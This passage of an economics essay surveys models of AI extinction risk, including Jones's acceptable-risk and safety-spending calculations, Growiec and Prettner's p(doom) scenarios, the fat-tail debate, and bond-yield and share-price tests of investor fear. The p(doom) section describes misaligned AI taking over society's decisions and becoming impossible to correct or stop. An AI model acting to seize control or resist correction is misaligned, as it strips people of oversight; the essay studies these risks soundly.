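Jones also considers a one-time choice. Society can adopt AI and face some probability that everyone dies immediately, or it can do without AI and continue to grow at 2% a year. The table shows the highest probability of extinction at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

| Relative risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
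|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is 2, even infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable extinction risk. It would lift wellbeing from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if incomes would otherwise stay flat. But ordinary growth will deliver half of this gain anyway, after discounting, so the acceptable risk is half of one in seven, or 7.1%. With exactly log utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

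Medical progress changes the results much more, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does. He supposes that AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. With an effective discount rate of 1%, a life is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of present wellbeing, at the old death rate and 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years, at the new one. That gain justifies a 25% risk of immediate death even if nobody gets any richer. A summary of Jones's lecture to Markus' Academy, an online series run from Princeton, describes this as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption.

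The median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power at 5%, which is almost exactly the highest acceptable risk if risk aversion is 2 and AI brings no medical benefits. So people who agree about the danger could still disagree about whether to go ahead with AI if they expect different medical benefits.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more that people value. If AI also halves death rates, the lower discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This is because longer lives mean more people alive in every later generation, and Jones's measure of welfare adds up everyone's wellbeing. Someone who doesn't think a larger population is better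 in itself has no reason to accept that result.

The medical argument also assumes that society must choose between AI now and no AI. Suppose it could wait ten years while researchers made the technology safer. In Jones's model, AI would have saved 0.5% of the population each year, so about 5% would die because of the wait. Leaving aside lost income, waiting would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced.

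*‘The AI Dilemma’*, Tom Houlden's extension of the model for effective altruists, examines pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases where he had previously found that it was not. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, whose work Jones discusses, suggest that faster growth may sometimes be safer, because a richer society can afford more protection and so spends less time in danger.

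Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Each individual faces the same risk in both cases, but only extinction leaves no one to rebuild. He notes that many people regard extinction as worse, which would justify lower limits than those in his table.

### How much to spend on safety

During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from this comparison because many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade. He admits that the analogy is limited, since Covid was brief and few people think 4% was the ideal amount to lose.

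His second argument uses the value of life directly. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per person of $85,000. If the danger comes once in the next ten to twenty years, this works out at 5% to 10% of income a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. It values eliminating the risk entirely, so the sensible amount to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

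Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, so Jones has to make assumptions. In his central case, the danger is ten years away and the chance of extinction is 1%. He assumes that half of this risk is removable and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk reduces the best spending level to 8.3% of GDP. Valuing one future generation as large as the present population raises it from 15.8% to 29.5%.

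He then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk of between 0% and 2%. Average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. Society should spend at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and nothing at all in 33%. Jones's approximate condition for spending nothing is

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

In the central case, spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk (an effectiveness of 0.5), the time horizon is ten years, and removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The product of 0.5, 10 and 0.6 is 3, and spending is worthwhile because this is above 1. The product would fall below 1 if the initial risk were 0.1%, or if safety measures were a fifth as effective.

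These spending figures don't seem to follow from Jones's assumptions, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and cuts the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point. Jones values life after those ten years at about 120 years of consumption, so the cut is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, a quarter of what it costs. He appears to have compared ten years of spending with a benefit measured in single years.

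If both sides use the same units, the best level of spending in his central case is zero. It rises above zero once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, and reaches about 8% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, the AI researchers' median estimate.

A more modest version of Jones's conclusion is much easier to defend. Spending 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years, roughly $29 billion a year in the US, would cost a hundredth of a year's GDP. If a life is valued at 120 years of consumption, that spending would pay for itself by lowering the chance of extinction by one in 12,000. Someone who thinks the total risk is only 1% could easily believe that well-chosen research would achieve this. Standard cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify spending large sums to reduce small risks, but it justifies spending 8% of GDP only if the risk is higher, or reducing it is cheaper, than Jones assumes.

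### When the danger grows with the economy

Jones's spending model treats extinction as a hazard that society faces once. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also considers dangers that appear later or grow with output. Growiec and Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, circulated the first version in January 2025. They define transformative AI more narrowly than most, as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

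Their scenarios depend on four probabilities: that such AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over society's main decisions (*p*₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (*p*₃), and that an initially aligned system later goes wrong and can't be corrected (*p*₄). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 12.5% plus 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner chose other sets of numbers to match the estimates of people such as Hinton and LeCun, but those sets are illustrations that the experts did not supply themselves.

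An AI could cause disaster without being hostile. It might maximise a measure of human consumption that left out something essential, such as fresh water. The side effects of rapid growth could build up unnoticed. Or the AI could stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it.

Growiec and Prettner assume that the economy can grow by 20% to 30% a year only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. Without a takeover, they assume growth of 1.75% a year. The conflict between wealth and safety is therefore an assumption of the model, and an economist who thinks people could stay in charge and still have fast growth would reject it.

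The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction worth accepting for growth of 30% a year, assuming a 3% discount rate. The last column repeats the calculation using Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| Relative risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner | Recalculated with *v* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

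When risk aversion exceeds 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so the acceptable risk falls, as in Jones's model. It falls almost to zero because of a further assumption that people are already very close to that limit. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and their results fit a present level of about 47,000. That looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. With risk aversion of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption. People have almost nothing left to gain from consuming more, so almost no risk is worth taking.

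With Jones's valuation, the limits at 1.5 and 2 are still far below the limit for log utility, but they are of the same order of magnitude as the experts' estimates of the risk. Whether to go ahead would then depend on which estimate was right. With Growiec and Prettner's valuation, even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would be too high.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient above 1 because most empirical estimates are in that range. These estimates come largely from people's decisions about their own spending, saving and work. They acknowledge that people's willingness to move spending between years may reveal little about their willingness to risk extinction. They also point out that a few politicians and company heads, who could be unusually comfortable with risk, may make the decision for everyone.

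In another scenario, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of danger. If growth is 30% and risk aversion is 1.5 or more, society should then never hand control to the AI unless the link between output and danger is extremely weak. Extra consumption adds less and less to wellbeing while the danger keeps increasing, so more growth eventually does more harm than good. By then, people can no longer tell the AI to stop.

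If the hazard rate instead levels off, the highest long-run rate society can accept is about 1.7% a year with log utility but only 0.009% with risk aversion of 1.5. Both figures again depend on how the model values life.

Discounting also leads to the odd conclusion that, with the same growth and discount rate and risk aversion of 1.5, society should accept certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that date carries only 0.28% of the total weight, which is why the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is also 0.28%. Leigh objected to discounting for this reason. In the model, a constant background risk of extinction has the same effect as a higher discount rate, which is why some economists look for signs in interest rates that people fear extinction.

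Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much society should be willing to pay for safety. With log utility, it should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption would return to its original level in seven years. Even if the chances of misalignment and of a later failure are only 1% each, they find that society should give up at least 10% of consumption. They cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Their calculations assume complete safety, which no research can guarantee, but actual spending is so much lower that far less effective research could still be worth more than it costs.

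### The older dispute over fat tails

Climate economists had already argued about whether cost-benefit analysis can handle catastrophes at all. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman put forward what he called the "dismal theorem", which applies to fat-tailed risks, where the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. He argued that catastrophes tend to have fat tails because people have no experience of them, and so can't learn enough to rule out the worst.

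The expected value of saving a dollar for possible disasters can be infinite, even if worse disasters are less likely. With risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen tenfold, and 10,000 times as much after a hundredfold fall. Suppose that a tenfold fall has a probability of one in 1,000, a hundredfold fall one in 10,000, and so on. These disasters then add 0.1, 1, 10 and so on to the expected value of the dollar, without limit. On this calculation, society should give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst case. In Weitzman's fat tails, the probabilities fall even more slowly, so the sum is infinite for lower levels of risk aversion too.

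Weitzman put a limit on the loss to avoid recommending that society give up everything. The limit is similar to the value that governments place on a life, but applied to civilisation or the natural world. How much to give up then depends heavily on that limit and on the probability of extreme outcomes. For climate change, he used a 5% chance that warming eventually exceeds 10°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 20°C, and called both figures "wildly uncertain".

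William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009). He accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. If the tail is thinner, or the harm from the worst outcome is finite, the sum is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. Nordhaus (2010) restated the point in a paper on extreme events, arguing that whether the theorem holds depends on both the structure of the uncertainty and the degree of risk aversion.

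Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, said he cared more about the basic idea than its mathematical form. Carbon dioxide had stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years before industrialisation, and had since reached 385. He thought it implausible that standard models could treat such a large rise as an ordinary policy problem. He also objected that these models estimate the damage from extreme heat by extending a curve fitted to mild warming, and that a different curve could justify much deeper cuts in emissions. When Nordhaus criticised his utility function for producing extreme results, Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same kind of function. The argument continued in a symposium with Robert Pindyck, to which Weitzman (2011) contributed.

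The economic models of AI avoid infinite losses by counting death as zero wellbeing, so the loss from extinction is large but finite. Nordhaus thought cost-benefit analysis works under this kind of condition. Weitzman's warning still applies, though, because the results depend on a limit that the modeller chooses. Raising the value of a year of life from six years of consumption to 47,000 lowers the acceptable risk from 8% to 0.001%.

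### Where the models appeared and who uses them

*The AI Dilemma* appeared in 2024 in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a leading general economics journal. The earlier draft's acknowledgements mention seminars at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and several universities. The paper on safety spending became a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a University of Chicago Press book. Jones also presented it in July 2025 at a meeting of growth economists organised by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main US network of academic economists. He thanks Acemoglu, among others, for comments, though this doesn't mean that Acemoglu agrees with him.

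Growiec and Prettner thank two anonymous reviewers and an editor, so their paper has been through at least part of a journal's review. Poland's National Science Centre, a public funding agency, supported the research with a grant for work on whether AI will bring extinction or abundance. Growiec and Prettner also discussed the research at a joint seminar of the Polish and Swiss central banks in October 2025.

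Citations are a weaker measure of how many economists work on extinction. Recent papers that cite Jones include one on how companies use AI to set prices and another on the data economy, subjects that have little to do with human survival.

Jones's figures on safety spending have reached a wider audience. A column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, said that an estimate of actual spending was 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. The column also quoted Anton Korinek, who helped organise the conference behind the book, on why the economists didn't wait years for journals: "There is some urgency to get things out." In *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, Klement repeated Jones's numbers to readers of his investing newsletter, including the 8.3% and 29.5% of GDP that seem to rest on mismatched units. He pointed out that Jones's central estimate was four times what the US government spends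 on defence.

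## What interest rates and share prices show

Cowen wants people who expect AI to kill everyone to produce a model and to trade on their forecast. He argues that if they are right, fear should start to move markets before the disaster, so anyone who saw it coming could make a profit, which would make the warning credible. His colleague Alex Tabarrok once called such a bet "a tax on bullshit", because being wrong costs money. In September 2026 The Economist looked for trades that would meet Cowen's challenge, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*.

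Such trades exist for the milder dangers. Concern about AI-assisted hacking has helped lift cybersecurity shares, and CrowdStrike's price more than doubled in six months, to nearly 200 times its forecast earnings. Hackers often target financial firms, and smaller ones are more vulnerable, so a pessimist could also bet against regional banks by buying credit-default swaps, which pay out if a bank fails to repay its debts. Insurance against damage from AI would be a more direct hedge, but few insurers offer it.

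None of this works for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Suppose a bank offered a contract that paid $1 million if AI wiped out humanity by 2036. A buyer should pay nothing for it whether she thinks the chance is 0.01% or 50%, so its price would reveal nothing about what people believe.

A bet on extinction therefore has to pay out before extinction happens, as other people become afraid of it. Interest rates are the most promising place to look for that fear, because people who expect the world to end have less reason to save.

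### Why extinction risk should raise interest rates

In January 2023 three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, used this idea to test whether investors expected transformative AI within a few decades. They argued that if investors did, long-term real interest rates would be high, whether investors thought AI would make everyone rich or kill everyone.

The reasoning starts with a single loan. A saver lends one unit of consumption for a year at the real interest rate *r*. She gives up the wellbeing that the unit would have brought her now, *u*′(*c*₀). A year later she gets back 1 + *r* units, each worth *u*′(*c*₁) to her, but only if humanity still exists, which has probability 1 − *h*. She also cares a little less about next year than about this year, at a rate of impatience *ρ*. If lending brought her more wellbeing than it cost, she and others like her would lend more, and the interest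 rate would fall until the two sides were equal:

*u*′(*c*₀) = (1 + *r*) × (1 − *h*) × *u*′(*c*₁) ÷ (1 + *ρ*)

If her consumption grows at a rate *g*, an extra unit will be worth less to her next year, by roughly *γ* × *g*, where *γ* is her relative risk aversion. For small numbers the condition simplifies to

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

Chow and colleagues assume impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1. With growth of 2% and no danger of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone knows that AI is about to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate is 31%. People who expect to be rich soon would rather borrow than save, so borrowers have to offer far more interest to get a loan. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data Chow and colleagues examined.

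If growth stays at 2%, adding a 1% annual risk of extinction, roughly Hubinger's estimate, raises the interest rate from 3% to only 4%. The AI specialists' estimate from the 2022 tournament would add only about 0.04 percentage points, less than bond yields often move in a day. The test is therefore much better at detecting a belief in explosive growth than a belief in the levels of extinction risk that most AI researchers have in mind.

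Expectations of explosive growth are also harder to detect if investors merely think it possible. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) pointed out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on asset prices, because an extra dollar is worth nothing to someone who is dead or who already has everything she could want. If investors see a probability *p* that one or the other happens before a bond matures in *T* years, the bond's price falls by the fraction *p*, and its yield rises by about −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ *T*.

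| Chance of doom or bliss before the bond matures | Extra yield on a 10-year bond | Extra yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A longer bond spreads the compensation for extinction risk over more years, so if investors saw a 10% chance of extinction by the 2050s, 30-year yields would be only a third of a percentage point higher.

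### What long-term rates have done

The US 30-year real interest rate was below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7% over the year, and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not assign a high probability to either explosive growth or extinction over the next 30 to 50 years. If investors were badly wrong, there was at least $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone.

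The argument is convincing for the near future. If investors had seen a 50% chance of doom or bliss by the end of 2032, the ten-year real yield would have been about seven points higher than otherwise, but the actual yield was 1.6%. The argument is much weaker for a modest risk. With 2% growth, 1% impatience and no danger, the formula predicts a real rate of 3%, which is more than two points above the 2022 average. That error is too large for us to use the formula to check whether investors have added one point for Hubinger's risk.

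The formula might still correctly predict how rates change when expectations change. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* by comparing real rates with later economic growth. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated real rates by subtracting a guess at expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. To avoid that guess, they used inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. The results were similar with ordinary bonds and professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and with bursts of valuable patents, which raise expected growth for reasons largely unconnected with interest rates.

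The periods overlap and these economies tend to grow together, so the charts contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. None of the four countries with inflation-linked data had growth anywhere near 30%, so applying the results to transformative AI requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

Chow and colleagues found almost no research on interest rates and existential risk, and relied mainly on studies of people who expected to die early. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies found that Americans who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less. These results support the idea that people save less when they expect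 to die sooner, though people who expect only their own early death may still save for their children, a reason to save that expecting extinction would remove.

The latest version of the paper, from June 2026, keeps the central result. According to Andrews and Farboodi, its appendix also lists models in which higher expected growth leaves rates flat or lowers them. In 2023, by contrast, Chow and colleagues wrote that "every mainstream economic model" predicted higher rates. In some of the models in the appendix, consumers are short-sighted or compare their spending with what they are used to seeing others spend. In others, growth takes the form of new kinds of goods.

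Rates have risen a good deal since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He thought the rise was probably due to central banks' fight against inflation, and that AI companies were probably adding to it by borrowing for data centres, citing a Meta bond of about $27 billion. Governments with large deficits compete for the same savings. By October, Berezin put real yields near 3%. Cowen had predicted in a newspaper column that real rates would rise for a long time because an AI boom would need so much investment.

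None of these explanations requires anyone to fear extinction. By the table above, though, a rise from 0.7% to 2.75% is also roughly what we would see if investors had gone from ruling out doom and bliss to giving them nearly even odds by the 2050s. We can't tell from the yield alone which explanation is right. Halperin thought current rates ruled out only a confident expectation of something like 30% growth within the next decade or two, and that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in them.

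### How bond yields moved when new AI models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at bond yields around the release of new models. They explained in *What the markets really think about AI* (The Japan Times, 2025) that markets combine the views of many investors who have money at stake. If AI news changes what those investors expect for the whole economy, it should move even the price of government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

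The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model. Andrews and Farboodi found a median fall of similar size in their September 2025 version, which covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024.

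The interest-rate test predicts the opposite if investors are becoming more afraid of extinction or more hopeful about explosive growth.

To test whether the falls could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields had moved around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. For a window of 30 days, it would do so 13% of the time, which is not strong evidence.

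The pattern is clearer when they separate good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts on the website Metaculus of when the first general AI will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases, and yields fell clearly around those. The probability of a change at least that large arising by chance was 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. Yields hardly changed around the other 13 releases, when the forecast moved later. The results do not depend on any single release, including that of GPT-4, which came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

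Oddly, disappointing releases did not raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't very disappointing. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose by 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 "slower" releases, compared with 1.3 around the "faster" ones.

It is much harder to say what investors concluded from the releases. In a simple model like the one behind the formula above, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the annual probability of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points, or did some of both. If the whole effect came from doom and bliss, their annual probability would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points over the 30 releases.

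That can't be right, because a probability can fall by 2.9 points only if it starts at 2.9% or more, and the 30-year real yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Impatience and expected growth would together have had to contribute −1.3% or less to the yield. Andrews and Farboodi also find the size of the implied changes surprising and call some of the model's assumptions implausible.

They have another reason to think that doom and bliss aren't the whole explanation. Either outcome would make both ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds worthless. If only the probability of doom or bliss had changed, the prices of two such bonds maturing on the same day would have moved by the same proportion. But at longer maturities, the prices of ordinary bonds rose relative to those of inflation-linked ones, so something else changed too, possibly expected inflation.

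Other economists have proposed reasons why yields would fall even if AI news made investors more optimistic about growth. If the gains go mainly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their income, there will be more money to lend. Faster growth could also bring in more tax and make US government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi tested this by looking at the price of insurance against a US default, and found no strong pattern around the releases. The bond manager PIMCO cites their study in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* and thinks AI may lower real rates in the medium term, through precautionary saving and better public finances, even if it raises growth later.

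Daniel Björkegren, who built on an earlier version of the study, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields may have risen because investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely or because they worry more about misuse, since either would raise yields.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will affect the whole economy. Their results support this reasonably well, at least for the shorter window, but they aren't evidence that investors have become more worried about extinction.

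### Why frightened savers might not move rates

One objection to the interest-rate test is that too few investors worry about extinction to affect prices. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If people who accept Hubinger's estimate own 5% of all wealth and everyone else puts the hazard at zero, the average hazard is about 0.05% a year, which raises yields by about 0.05 percentage points.

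In principle, the few people who are worried could increase their influence on prices by betting against everyone else. An investor who expects real rates to rise can borrow a long-term bond, sell it, and buy it back more cheaply once its yield has risen. But she profits only if other people become alarmed soon enough, and until then she has to put up collateral and cover any losses. Ordinary households have even fewer options, since hardly anyone will lend them money for decades without collateral.

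A professional who made this bet at the end of 2022 would have profited, because the 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% to 2.75% by March 2026. An inflation-linked bond with a single payment after 30 years would have lost roughly a fifth of its real value over that period. By Cowen's standard, the trade should make her fears more credible. But monetary policy and corporate borrowing could explain the whole rise in yields, so the profit would be weak evidence that she was right to fear AI.

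Another objection is that people who expect disaster may not spend more. They may plan only for the outcomes in which they survive, as Berezin advised his clients to do, and so save as much as ever. The studies from Malawi and of Huntington's disease suggest that most people who face an early death don't behave this way, but nobody has tested whether this holds for extinction.

A more serious problem is that people who fear extinction usually fear smaller disasters too, which give them a reason to save more. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that AI halves everyone's consumption while government bonds continue to pay. With risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. The expected value of a dollar next year rises by 3% (a 1% chance of three dollars' worth of extra benefit), so savers will accept an interest rate about three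 points lower. A 1% chance of extinction raises the rate by only one point, so an investor who believed in both dangers would accept a lower rate than one who believed in neither.

This makes low interest rates very hard to interpret. We would expect them if investors are calm about AI, but also if investors think AI could kill everyone and is equally likely to leave them alive but much poorer. The second explanation depends on how bad the smaller disaster is. If it cut consumption by 10% instead of half, it would lower the rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the fear of extinction would push rates up overall.

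People may also save to own part of the AI economy. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI eventually takes over all work and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. In the main version, a household that owns 10% more capital when this happens gets 10% more of the AI labour. Capital is then worth more than the income it produces today, because it also gives its owner a claim on future AI labour. People will lend money instead of buying capital only if the interest rate is high enough to make up for not having that claim.

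As a result, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Every household saves more and consumes less, so none gets a larger share. Rates also rise years before the AI arrives, whereas in the simple formula a one-year rate depends only on growth and danger during the coming year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) overlooked this when it described a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving within 20 years. The low rate would count against AGI arriving that soon in Maresca's model, but not under the simple formula.

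A year later Maresca reached the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI could push the interest rate on safe loans to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who invest in risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may own few such assets and depend on wages that AI threatens, so they expect to be poorer and try to save more. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes another model, based on AI companies' spending, in which people save heavily as a precaution and rates rise moderately.

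Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2023. They argued that prices depend mostly on the wealthy, who would also want to spend more if they expected to become much richer, and that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting most people. Their argument is plausible if rich and poor people invest in the same assets, but Maresca's second model depends on them investing in different ones.

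In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, which Marginal Revolution quoted in January 2025, Decker objects that growth can mean either more of the same goods or goods that people couldn't buy before at any price. Someone who expects only to own more next year has little reason to save, but someone with a disease that AI may learn to cure by 2040 has an excellent reason, because a dollar will do far more for her once there is a cure. Decker concludes that the approach of AGI could increase saving and lower interest rates.

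The objection applies only to hopes of growth, and Decker accepts the original reasoning about fear of extinction. But the objection still makes that fear harder to see in the data. If some investors are saving for cures while others are spending because they expect extinction, the two effects could cancel out and leave rates looking normal.

### Why a share can rise while its buyers fear extinction

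Share prices are even less informative than interest rates about fear of extinction. Extinction would make every investment worthless, so the risk of it gives investors no reason to prefer one to another. Andrews and Farboodi prove that when two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on outcomes in which money still has value.

An AI company's share price can rise even as investors come to think extinction is more likely. Suppose they see a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years. If humanity survives, an AI company's share will pay $200 at the end of the decade and a supermarket's share will pay $100. Ignoring interest, the shares are worth $180 and $90 today. Then the AI company releases a model so capable that investors raise their estimate of the chance of extinction to 20%, but also expect the company's profits, and so its share's payout, to double.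 The AI share is now worth 80% of $400, or $320, a gain of 78%, while the supermarket's share has fallen to $80.

*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* similarly argues that AI companies can earn large profits from transformative AI only if it turns out to be aligned, so high share prices can reflect hopes of a good outcome but not the chance of a bad one. Even those hopes are hard to infer from share prices, because explosive growth would raise interest rates as well as profits, and higher rates make future profits worth less today. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, generally moved more around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied than around random dates.

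In the example, extinction risk does show up in the supermarket's share, which lost 11% although nothing about the business had changed. Greater danger should lower the price of every future payment compared with the value of spending money now. The clearest case is an imaginary asset that entitles its owner to all of humanity's future consumption. With log utility, doubling consumption halves the value of each unit, so growth has no effect on the asset's value. Each future year's consumption is worth as much as this year's, except for the discount due to impatience and the chance that nobody is alive to enjoy it:

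price = *c*₀ ∫₀^∞ e^(−(*ρ* + *h*)*t*) d*t* = *c*₀ ÷ (*ρ* + *h*)

With impatience of 1% a year and no extinction risk, the asset is worth 100 years of present consumption. A permanent extinction risk of 1% a year halves this to 50 years.

A fall of that size would be easy to notice, but the calculation depends on low impatience and a danger that never goes away. If impatience is 4%, the same hazard lowers the price from 25 years of consumption to 20, a drop of a fifth. If impatience is 1% but the danger is a 10% chance of extinction over the next ten years and none afterwards, the price falls by only about 10%, and stock markets often fall that much for other reasons.

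Investors can't buy an asset whose payouts track total consumption. Shares are claims on profits, whereas most consumption is paid for out of wages, and AI could increase profits at workers' expense. The S&P 500's fall of 0.5% on the Monday after the September warnings therefore doesn't prove that investors dismissed them. Some may have accepted the risk long before, and others may have raised their profit forecasts at the same time.

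Fear of losing income to AI could push AI shares up. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, describes investors who expect AI to take away much of their income and buy AI shares because those would pay best when they most needed the money. Most people can't buy into private AI companies, so they pay extra for listed shares. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had an AI write nearly all of the paper, which illustrates a possibility but doesn't measure how many investors think this way. The shares would protect investors against becoming poor, but wouldn't help them if AI killed them.

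A better way to look for fear of extinction in asset prices would be to compare things people can enjoy now with things that pay off later. Investors who feared extinction should pay more for yachts, which they can enjoy this summer, relative to new factories, which take decades to earn back their cost. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* suggested comparing consumption assets with productive ones in this way, and judged in 2023 that asset prices looked "pretty normal". The comparison would be harder to interpret now, because people who have become rich from AI shares also buy yachts, which could raise yacht prices even if nobody feared extinction.

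## The Anthropic share sale and the insurance market

Investors can buy a bond or a share without explaining why, but lawyers who draft a prospectus and insurers who draft a policy have to describe the dangers of AI in words that a court may later hold them to. Lawyers and insurers did so in 2026, when Anthropic offered shares to the public and American insurers gained standard clauses that exclude damage caused by generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code.

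### What Anthropic admitted

In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) joked that Anthropic's prospectus would offer "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring about the collapse of civilisation. The real prospectus, which became public on 26 October, had a similar warning. In it, Anthropic reported a concern that advanced AI systems "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build in enough safeguards and oversight. The danger would be greatest if people misused the systems, turned them into weapons or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which sold shares in June.

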